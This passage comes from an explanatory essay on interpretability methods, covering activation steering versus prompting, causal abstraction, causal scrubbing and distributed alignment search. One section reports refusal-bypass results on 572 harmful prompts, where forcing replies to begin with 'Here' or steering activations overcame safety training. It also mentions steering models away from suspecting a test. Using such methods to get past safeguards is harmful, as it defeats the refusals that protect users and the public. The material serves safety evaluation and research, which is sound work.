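for 50 values of α between 0 and 1 and measured how far the final-layer activation moved. At α = 0 and α = 1 the states are natural, and in between almost certainly no prompt produces them. If the model treated unfamiliar states as something wholly new, the output should have gone astray in the middle. In fact it barely moved at first, jumped sharply, and then settled near the output for the other prompt. Most of the in-between states acted like one or the other of the natural ones.

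They call the flat stretches stable regions. Randomly initialized models had none, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Between prompts with similar meanings, such as a dusty book giving off "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed gradually, which they interpret as both prompts lying in one region. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the Gemma family was an exception.

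Distance alone is a poor guide to behavior. When Mishra and colleagues replaced each steered activation with the closest natural one their search found, they usually got back the original prompt, which the model refuses. Yet the model complied when steered. A steering vector works because it pushes the state in a direction the model is sensitive to. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) supports this: small pushes to an activation have little effect, but how little depends on the direction of the push, even when researchers hold the activation's length constant.

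*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that a model's layers funnel disturbed activations back toward certain regions, called basins, and that steering moves activations from one basin to another. Steering was better at switching the model's language when its strength was adjusted so that activations crossed between basins. If this is right, the useful question about a steered state is whether any prompt leads into the same basin. The paper also found that natural activations differ geometrically from artificial ones with similar statistics, so an activation with typical statistics isn't necessarily a natural one.

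The path of an intervention also matters, because natural activations for a graded quantity can lie along a curve, and steering in a straight line moves them off it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied one such quantity, the mean of a distribution of numbers, which ranged between 300 and 700. It reports that straight-line steering led to predictions that fit none of the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept predictions much closer to them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found the same contrast in four settings. Both kinds of steering probably produce states that no prompt matches exactly, but only straight-line steering makes the model act in ways that it otherwise wouldn't.

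### Do prompting and steering do the same thing?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that prompts and steering vectors are two ways of changing how strongly a model believes in some concept, such as that it should answer as a psychopath would. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior. If so, the two effects should add up on the scale of log odds:

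log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the model's starting point. The other letters are constants fitted to data, and α makes each further example count for less. Suppose that a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. With steering at m = 1, it needs only 4, so the steering has the same effect as 12 more examples.

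They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. For five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. It also predicted how many examples the model needed before its answers shifted, with a correlation of 0.97. The probability predictions were about as good for two other models of similar size and one with 70 billion parameters.

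This is good evidence that prompting and steering have interchangeable effects on the odds of an answer. But the probability of a yes-or-no answer, averaged over many prompts, can't show whether the internal states are alike. Mishra and colleagues similarly reply that two methods can produce similar behavior and still work differently inside the model. The formula also fails at large steering strengths, where the model's answers drifted to chance even with a long prompt full of examples.

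Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compare the states directly. They take a reply that the model wrote under some instruction, such as to flatter the user, and run the model on that reply both with and without the instruction. At each token i of the reply, the difference is a vector Δ_i, so

activation with the instruction = activation without it + Δ_i

Prompting looks like steering with a separate vector for every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, these vectors were large at some tokens and almost zero at others. Common steering methods add the same vector with the same strength at every token, so they don't work the way prompting does.

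To measure the gap, they divide the size of the error by the size of the prompt's own effect:

error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

Unsteered activations have an error of 1. Steering with a constant vector at a single layer raised the error at that layer above 1, which means it moved the activations further from the prompted ones. In later layers the error fell below 1, which suggests that the rest of the network partly corrected the disturbance.

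They also trained a version that sets the steering strength separately for each token and acts at every layer. From layer 10 onward, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than activations from different instructions for the same trait were to each other. So a steered state can be closer to a prompted state than the state from a reworded prompt would be, even if no prompt can produce it exactly.

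Closeness seemed to help with behavior as well. On a 100-point scale of how strongly Llama-3.2-3B showed a requested trait when its answers were as coherent as under prompting, prompting scored 91.5, a standard difference-of-means vector at one layer scored 28.9, and the token-by-token version scored 92.5. However, constant vectors at every layer, trained to imitate prompting, scored 95.8, so copying the uneven pattern at the point of intervention isn't necessary for a high score.

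Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show how a match could arise inside a single attention head. A head outputs a weighted average of the information v_j from each token, with weights a_j. Adding a prompt token p puts one more term in that average. To get the same output without p, steer an existing token t so that its new weight and information satisfy

a_t* = a_t + a_p

a_t* v_t* = a_t v_t + a_p v_p

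Token t then has the combined effect of both. This is possible if some change to t's activation alters the weight it receives but not the information it passes on. The result holds for one layer, with the other activations fixed, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that it extends to a full model. In experiments on OLMo 3 7B, the match got worse as they added prompt tokens or steered more positions.

Zhu and Zhu also found that steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. In one example, the model's next word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Some of the effect may therefore come from the text the model has already written, which a prompt could also contain. Zhu and Zhu do not determine how much comes from that text and how much from the altered activations.

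### When is the response informative?

A network's response to a state that no input produces can be good evidence about its later layers. If subtracting a refusal direction makes a model comply, then something in the later layers was sensitive to that direction, whether or not a prompt could have removed it. The evidence is stronger when the altered state stays close to the states that prompts produce. Heyman and Vandeputte measure this closeness against the variation between equivalent prompts. When the altered state is far from natural ones, the result may depend on pathways that the network never uses on real input, and part of the response may be a reaction to the disturbance itself. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that when researchers added random noise to the activations for one of two sentences, or zeroed a random share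 of them, models could identify the disturbed sentence at levels where they could still answer simple questions.

For predictions about deployment, it matters who can change the activations. Anyone can steer a model whose weights are public, and a developer may ship a model with steering built in, in which case tests of the steered model are tests of the product. A user of a closed model can usually only type. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that forces the model's reply to begin with "Here". They counted how often the models answered 572 harmful prompts, treating any reply without a typical refusal phrase as an answer:

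| Model | No attack | Reply forced to begin with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-1b | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well even while its activations are disturbed. In the last row, steering still overcame the trained model's refusal, but the prompt attack never worked. A safety team that looked only at the steering result would have concluded that the training achieved little, even though it stopped this attack completely. That doesn't show the model is safe from other prompts, since only one attack was tested. Researchers face the same difficulty when they steer a model away from suspecting a test in order to predict how it acts in use, because its behavior under steering may not match its behavior on real inputs.

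Tampering with a model can still give a useful pessimistic estimate of what prompts could make it do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared prompt attacks with attacks that alter the model itself. In eight of nine models, further training to undo the safeguards produced at least as much harmful compliance as the best of five prompt attacks. But the success of the two kinds of attack was not clearly correlated across models, so knowing which model was most vulnerable to tampering didn't help predict which was most vulnerable to prompts.

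## Can interventions tell apart mechanisms that agree on every input?

An intervention can also be informative without creating an unusual state. The network that adds three numbers is one example, and it is small enough to work through completely.

### Two ways to add three numbers

Take two networks that each add a, b and c. They store different partial sums at the same internal site:

network 1: (a + b) + c, with a + b at the site

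network 2: a + (b + c), with b + c at the site

Both give the right total every time. They are extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every input, whatever their internal steps.

Now we run each network on a base input of (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on a source input of (10, 20, 40), which gives 70. We then run the base input again, but replace the site's value with its value from the source run. In network 1, the site now holds 10 + 20 = 30, and the network adds the base's c, 3, to output 33. In network 2, the site holds 20 + 40 = 60, and the network adds the base's a, 1, to output 61.

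These inputs also rule out other possibilities. Any of the three numbers might reach the output by way of the site, which makes eight combinations, and each has its own output:

| What the site carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing | 6 |
| a | 15 |
| b | 24 |
| a + b | 33 |
| c | 43 |
| a + c | 52 |
| b + c | 61 |
| a + b + c | 70 |

Other pairs of inputs distinguish fewer of these mechanisms. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 6). The output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the site holds a + b, and 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 if it holds b + c. But they accept the hypothesis only if its predictions are right for every pair of inputs.

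### Does this answer the skeptic?

Without any swap, both networks also output 33 on the input (10, 20, 3) and 61 on (1, 20, 40). We learn from the swap which site carries which quantity. In network 1, replacing the value at this site has the same effect as changing a and b and leaving c alone.

All the possible swaps form a table with a row for every base input and a column for every source input. Each cell contains the output after the swap. Where the base and the source are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the diagonal contains the network's ordinary outputs. If a, b and c each range from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million cells, and behavioral testing can fill in only the 1,000 cells on the diagonal. Our two networks have identical diagonals, but elsewhere they agree only when a − c is the same for the base and the source, so they differ in about 93% of all cells.

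The skeptic is right that every cell contains an output, but the full table contains information that the diagonal doesn't. So I think interventions teach us more than behavior alone would.

The skeptic could fairly call the extra information useless for our two adding networks, since they agree on every input and nobody who uses them will ever notice the difference. But researchers can rarely test every input, and mechanisms that agree on all the tested ones may disagree on others. Suppose one program decides whether x is greater than y by checking whether x > y, and another by checking whether 1/x < 1/y. They agree on every pair of digits from 1 to 9. Given x = 2 and y = −1, the first answers yes and the second answers no, since 1/2 is not less than −1. Someone who knew which mechanism a program used could have predicted its answer without testing any negative numbers.

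### Causal abstraction, exactly

To turn the swap into a general test, let N be the network and A the algorithm that we think it implements. Suppose that a variable V in the algorithm, such as the partial sum a + b, corresponds to a site in the network. The hypothesis passes if

N[site ← source](base) = A[V ← source](base)

for every base and source. The left side is the network's output on the base input when the site has its value from the source run. The right side is the algorithm's output when V has its value from the source.

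Causal abstraction is the same idea for whole sets of variables and interventions. Geiger and colleagues use two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(N_i) = A_ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here N_i is the state of the network after the intervention, and A_ω(i) is the state of the algorithm after the matching one. So it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the algorithm.

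Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ N[site ← source](base) = A[V ← source](base) ]

The sum runs over a set D of base and source pairs, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. The two measures can differ greatly. On network 2, the hypothesis "the site holds a + b" has an IIA of 6.7% over all pairs of inputs with numbers from 1 to 10, even though the algorithm's ordinary outputs match the network's 100% of the time.

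Even a small task allows many more swaps than inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to solve the puzzle about two pairs of pictures, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. Each of the four places can hold any of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs. There are 81² = 6,561 ways to swap one of the two intermediate variables, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to swap both from separate sources. The network matched the algorithm on all of them.

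### A trained network that adds

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on a trained network rather than a hand-designed one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then examined which partial sums its layers contained.

A trained network has no labels showing where it represents each quantity, and one quantity may be spread over many neurons. Pîslar and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations and then swaps only some of the rotated dimensions, in this case 256. A rotation allows the search only modest freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that with more flexible maps, researchers can find a match even in networks that don't solve the task.

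Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and the researchers could locate each one. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In between, no partial sum described the network well. The hypothesis that GPT-2 adds the first two numbers first was only partly accurate, but it had a higher IIA than the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 can look back at the first number when it processes the second, but not ahead to the third.

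The hypothesis that a layer already contains the complete sum had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every layer, including early layers where no addition had happened yet. The 256 swapped dimensions carried everything about the input that affects the output, so swapping them made the network give its ordinary answer to the source input. Perfect IIA is therefore weak evidence when the hypothesis is this easy to satisfy.

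Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They built a combined algorithm that uses one partial sum for some inputs, another for others, and leaves the intermediate steps unspecified for the rest. The more inputs the algorithm assigns a partial sum to, the lower its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Larger models also perform tasks for which several mechanisms would give the same answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies interchange interventions and distributed alignment search to a Llama model, and reports that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the months of the year. Counting around a twelve-month circle could produce the same answers.

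### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes the value of a variable, and the researcher checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In causal scrubbing, the researcher instead makes swaps that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right, and checks whether the behavior stays the same. For example, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that to test the hypothesis that a component detects even inputs, the researcher can replace its activation on one even input with its activation on another and expect the same output.

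Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, turn this into an algorithm. They express a hypothesis as three things:

- G, the network as a graph of computational steps.
- I, a simpler graph whose steps are quantities that people can understand.
- c, a correspondence that matches each step in I with a step in G.

Any step in G without a counterpart in I is unimportant according to the hypothesis.

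In one example, the input has three numbers, and parts A, B and C of the network feed into part D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of those two is, and C doesn't matter. Take the input (5, 6, 7). We can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. We can replace C's activation with its activation on any input.

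The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. Draw an input x at random from the dataset and start at the network's output.
2. Look at each step that feeds into the current one. If it has a counterpart in I, draw another input that gives the counterpart the same value as x does. Compute the step's activation on this new input, applying the same procedure to everything that feeds into it.
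3. If the step has no counterpart, use its activation on a random input.
4. Run the current step on the activations collected in this way.
5. Repeat for many values of x, and average the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are.

A single output can end up depending on many different inputs. To score the hypothesis, Chan and colleagues compare three losses:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

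L_shuffled is the loss when the network's outputs are randomly reassigned to inputs. If the original loss is 0.2, the shuffled loss is 1.0 and the scrubbed loss is 0.3, the hypothesis recovers 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% of the loss.

Chan and colleagues used scrubbing to check their own account of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The main claims held up, but some detailed claims about how the model represents information did not.

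Researchers have also tested scrubbing on hand-built programs whose workings they already knew. One program added four digits from left to right, and they scored hypotheses for all 24 orders in which it might have added them. All 24 hypotheses predict the right total for every input, so behavioral tests would have scored them equally. Under scrubbing, the correct order had a loss of zero, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, since their sum is the same. Orders that implied different partial sums had higher losses, which grew as they got more of the computation wrong.

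### What scrubbing cannot separate

Scrubbing tests a hypothesis only at the level of detail in which it is stated. Suppose a program checks whether 1/x < 1/y, and our hypothesis has a single step, "x > y". On digits from 1 to 9, the hypothesis gets a perfect score, because scrubbing only swaps inputs that give the step the same value, and the program gives the same answer on all of them. The test therefore can't show whether the program computes reciprocals.

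We could test for this by making each reciprocal a separate step in the hypothesis. But each of those steps could itself work in several ways, and so on. The hypothesis "this part sorts a list" likewise fits both quicksort and mergesort, two standard sorting methods. To tell them apart, we need a hypothesis that includes their intermediate steps.

Chan and colleagues accept this limit. They say scrubbing tests a weaker claim than the one researchers usually have in mind and can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues object that in practice both methods tend to compare outputs without directly checking whether the intermediate values match.

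### When errors cancel

A more serious problem is that scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that is wrong even about the network's ordinary outputs. Suppose that a model receives two bits and should answer 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The model is bad at this and always returns the first bit. Our false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit fixed and picks the first at random, which makes the model's answer random:

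| Input | Correct answer | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average error is the same before and after scrubbing, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though scrubbing changed the error on every input.

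This can also happen to a model that does better than chance. Suppose a program adds up a list of digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the final number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time nothing changes and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the mistake and makes the error 0. The remaining quarter of the time a −1 becomes 1 and the error is 4, so the average error is still 2.

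Both models make mistakes, so the swaps can improve some answers and make others worse. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem in a language model. Suppose one attention head adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, another head subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3. The total is 10, so a researcher who knows only about the first head may conclude that it explains everything.

They also constructed a case where scrubbing gives the model information it doesn't have. The model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code it can't compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model sensibly guesses in easy rounds and says "I don't know" in hard ones.

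The false hypothesis is that the model answers hard rounds correctly. For a hard round where the answer is 1, scrubbing selects other inputs on which the model would answer 1 according to the hypothesis. Half of these are easy rounds where the model happened to guess 1. So the scrubbed model answers half of the hard rounds correctly, and its average score on them rises from 0 to 5. Its average score on easy rounds falls only from 0.5 to 0.25. An inflated score like this can hide a gap elsewhere in the hypothesis.

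Comparing losses on individual inputs would have exposed the problem with the two bits. Chan and colleagues prefer averages because part of a model's behavior may be noise, which they don't want an explanation to have to cover. They propose instead letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis, which restricts the allowed swaps. If this changes the score, the original hypothesis left something out. In the example with two bits, an opponent could require scrubbing to keep the first bit fixed whenever the second is 1. The inputs 01 and 11 then keep their errors of 1, the other two still have average errors of 0.5, and the overall average rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The true hypothesis, that the model returns the first bit, would have the same score whatever the opponent added. Chan and colleagues don't yet know how to handle an opponent who divides the network into steps in a way incompatible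 with the original hypothesis.

One of the designers of scrubbing has replied to these examples with a more modest interpretation of the method. Scrubbing tests a strong prediction of the hypothesis, that the average output will stay the same if we make all the allowed swaps at once. A wrong prediction counts against the hypothesis, while a correct one means it has passed one demanding test. Other tests remain, such as choosing the allowed swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. This seems right to me, and it makes the false positives matter much less, because any false theory can make some correct predictions.

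### What an explanation should predict

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that explanations of how a network computes should depend on intervention tests, even if several hypotheses can survive one, because a claim about computation is already a claim about interventions. On their view, explaining a behavior means finding what makes a difference to it and saying what would happen if things were different. A system implements an algorithm if, under a suitable relabeling of its internal states, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it. So "this network adds a and b first" is partly a claim about what happens when someone replaces the value at a site, and the swap that produced 33 is a direct test of it.

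It is hard to decide which relabelings are suitable. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare two circuits for the puzzle about pairs of pictures. The first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second computes the final answer in one step from all four pictures, and also records whether the first pair matches but never uses that record. Both circuits are right on every input. Changing the value for whether the first pair matches reverses the first circuit's answer but not the second's.

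But under one relabeling, the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm. The second circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, so the relabeling defines that variable as whether the unused record agrees with the final answer. To simulate a change to the first pair's variable, a researcher then has to replace some of the circuit's functions as well as its values. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this counts as implementation in a minimal sense, but they don't think every such claim explains much.

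Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a claim explains more if it also helps to predict new cases, including behavior after further training. Suppose that a child can solve the puzzle with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the judgments, the child should also succeed on a version with shapes and arrows, because only the pictures have changed. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to represent "these two are the same" represents sameness only in a narrower range of cases. They argue that such predictions are reliable only if the system itself works with the states in the explanation. This is one reason to prefer simple relabelings, such as rotations, over contrived ones.

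## Can the same intervention results fit several explanations?

Swapping internal values between runs distinguished two adding networks that behavioral tests could not tell apart, but only because the researcher knew which site to swap. In a trained network, the researcher has to find the site first, usually by training a search for it, and more explanations will pass the test when that search has more freedom.

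### Distributed alignment search

Single neurons seldom hold one quantity cleanly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two neurons and its output are

n1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

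n2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = n1 + n2 − 1.8

The network answers yes if the output is above zero, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

One hypothesis is that the network holds p in one place and q in another, then combines them. We can test this with a base input where only q is true and a source input where both are true. If the hypothesis is right, swapping in the source's value of p should change the answer to yes. But if we swap the first neuron, n1 becomes 0.60, n2 stays at 0.94, and the output is −0.26, so the answer is still no.

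The swap fails because each neuron mixes p and q. If we rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are

y1 = 0.94·n1 + 0.34·n2 = p

y2 = −0.34·n1 + 0.94·n2 = q

Now we swap y1 and rotate back. The neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, the output is 0.08, and the answer is yes, as the hypothesis predicts. The network does represent p and q separately, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons.

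Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. The researcher chooses a variable V in the proposed algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions k. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and apply a rotation R to both activations at the chosen layer.
2. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
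3. Compare the output with A[V ← source](base), the output of the algorithm after the same swap.
4. Adjust R slightly to make the two outputs more alike, and repeat with many other pairs.

The network's weights stay fixed. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on the puzzle about two pairs of pictures, with random vectors in place of pictures. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons to solve it, then tested three algorithms, each swapping up to 8 rotated dimensions per variable:

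| Algorithm | IIA at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each pair, then compare the judgments | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Judge the first pair, then do the rest in one step | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Store the first picture, then do the rest in one step | 52% | 53% | 51% |

All three algorithms always solve the puzzle, but the third scored only about 50% under swaps, no better than guessing. The scores come from the same data used to fit the rotations, which makes passing easier, so the third algorithm's failure is stronger evidence against it. The first two algorithms are compatible because the second differs only in leaving out a step.

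### Why training makes the test easier to pass

If the researcher names a site in advance, a failed swap counts against the hypothesis. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a rotation of the activations so that swaps produce the outputs the hypothesis predicts, and a failed swap during training only changes the rotation. Training therefore favors whichever part of the activations makes the results fit the hypothesis.

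Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers. In the network with two neurons, that is one number, the angle. When Pîslar and colleagues swapped 256 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, it was 256 × 512 = 131,072. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the size of the subspace.

A rotation is still a tight restriction because it can only turn the whole space. Researchers call any reversible function that re-expresses activations in new coordinates an "alignment map." An alignment map that can also bend the space has far more ways to make a swap succeed.

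### Any algorithm on any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm gets a perfect score on every network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the later layers give that answer.
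- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

To see how the proof works, take the network that computes a + (b + c), and the false hypothesis that its middle layer holds a + b. We can build a map that confirms the hypothesis:

1. Give every activation that some input produces a new set of coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the input, like a serial number.
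2. Let one coordinate stand for a + b. Swapping it from the run on (10, 20, 40) into the run on (1, 2, 3) puts one input's serial number next to another's. No input produces this combination, so we are free to decide which activation it corresponds to.
3. Choose an activation that makes the network output 33, as the false hypothesis predicts. The third assumption guarantees that there is one, and there are enough of them to give every combination its own.

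If we instead choose an activation that leads to 61, the same construction confirms the true hypothesis. Either way, the map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so the swap gives no evidence about how the network adds.

The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that training would find it. The researchers tried maps made from reversible neural networks, whose calculations can run backward. With these maps, the first two algorithms in the table scored close to 100% at every layer on the puzzle about pairs of pictures. So the low scores at layers 2 and 3 show only that a rotation can't isolate the two judgments there. The algorithm that stores the first picture stayed near 50%, probably because the map was too small to compute the complicated function required. When the researchers cut the training data to 1,000 examples, the map scored over 99% on them, presumably by memorizing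 them.

They then tested networks that couldn't do the task. On an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map reached more than 80% on the puzzle. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the ones about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm picks the answer by checking the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learn this task in training, but flexible maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

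An untrained network scrambles its input but keeps the information, since different inputs still lead to different activations. A flexible map can learn to unscramble that information and compute the answer itself, even though the untrained model fails the ordinary task. When the base and source inputs are the same, intervening through a reversible map changes nothing, so the model gives its usual, often wrong answer. Randomly chosen pairs are rarely identical, so a test based on them barely detects this failure. Researchers should therefore check ordinary accuracy alongside interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and be suspicious if IIA is higher.

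### Counting the explanations of a small network

The theorem relies on contrived maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many competing explanations without them, in networks so small that they could list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. There are several ways to compute it, for example:

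(p or q) and not (p and q)

(p and not q) or (q and not p)

They searched for explanations in two ways. The first started from the network. They listed its circuits, which are subsets of neurons and connections that link inputs to the output, and ran each one on its own. If a circuit gave the right answer every time, they looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched the activations of its neurons. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

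The other approach was to start from an algorithm. They counted 56 formulas of limited depth for XOR and tested two of them on this network. For each one, they tried every way of assigning its intermediate steps to groups of neurons and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such assignments, including some for each algorithm.

We can learn little about interventions from the larger number, because neither of the tests behind it involved a swap between runs. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs, and a label passed if it fitted the activations on ordinary inputs. The 159 assignments did pass swaps, but the test was easy. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, apart from the random noise that Méloux and colleagues added. Four of these pair an input with itself, and the other 12 each yield a single bit. The adding networks, by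 comparison, allowed about a million swaps, each with many possible outputs.

Some of the 159 may also be true at once. If one layer passes a value on to the next, both layers hold it, but Méloux and colleagues count the two locations as conflicting explanations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't necessarily show where each variable is.

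As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment that passed. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

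### Ways to rule out more explanations

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which assumes that networks store information along straight directions. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy, whereas a map with eight layers scored almost 100% from the start. But some features don't seem to be linear. Researchers have found, for instance, that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear map could miss these features, but a researcher who allows more complex maps has no agreed point at which to stop, which is the dilemma in the title of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

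*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also confirm false algorithms. The researchers tested the false rule that English verbs are singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". With a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation, swaps made a Pythia model behave as if it followed this rule. Rotations had a weaker effect, but Sutter and colleagues also prove that they can make a false algorithm pass under stricter conditions. So restricting the maps to linear ones rules out many false explanations but not all.

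Another check is to test the map on names that weren't in its training data. The first Pythia experiments used new sentences for testing but reused the names. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even flexible maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, flexible maps still scored 100% and linear ones did reasonably well. This is the most convincing of the checks, because a lookup table can't contain names missing from its training data. But it compares a trained model with an untrained one, and two algorithms could both pass on the trained model. To choose between them, researchers need inputs on which the algorithms predict different results after a swap.

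Researchers can also run the search on random networks to see what score it reaches there, as Geiger and colleagues did with the puzzle. In small random networks, DAS couldn't raise the score above chance, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as reassurance that DAS can't create new behavior from random structure. But the result for large layers suggests that a high score means little unless it is well above the score on a random network of the same size. Even then, the comparison shows only that training gave the network some relevant structure, which may fit several algorithms.

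The last option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

Work from 2026 disagrees about how far the competing explanations are equivalent:

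- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits were still not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But circuits with different parts were functionally interchangeable, so the search seemed to be picking from one class of equivalents.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested the same idea on circuits that resulted from different but defensible choices of method, and found that they were not interchangeable.
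- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer, and less common when it was confident.

Which circuit a researcher reports matters little if the circuits are interchangeable, but otherwise the report depends on an arbitrary choice. Researchers therefore have to measure whether circuits are equivalent, because circuits that reproduce the same behavior may not be.

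### Is this the same problem as in behavioral testing?

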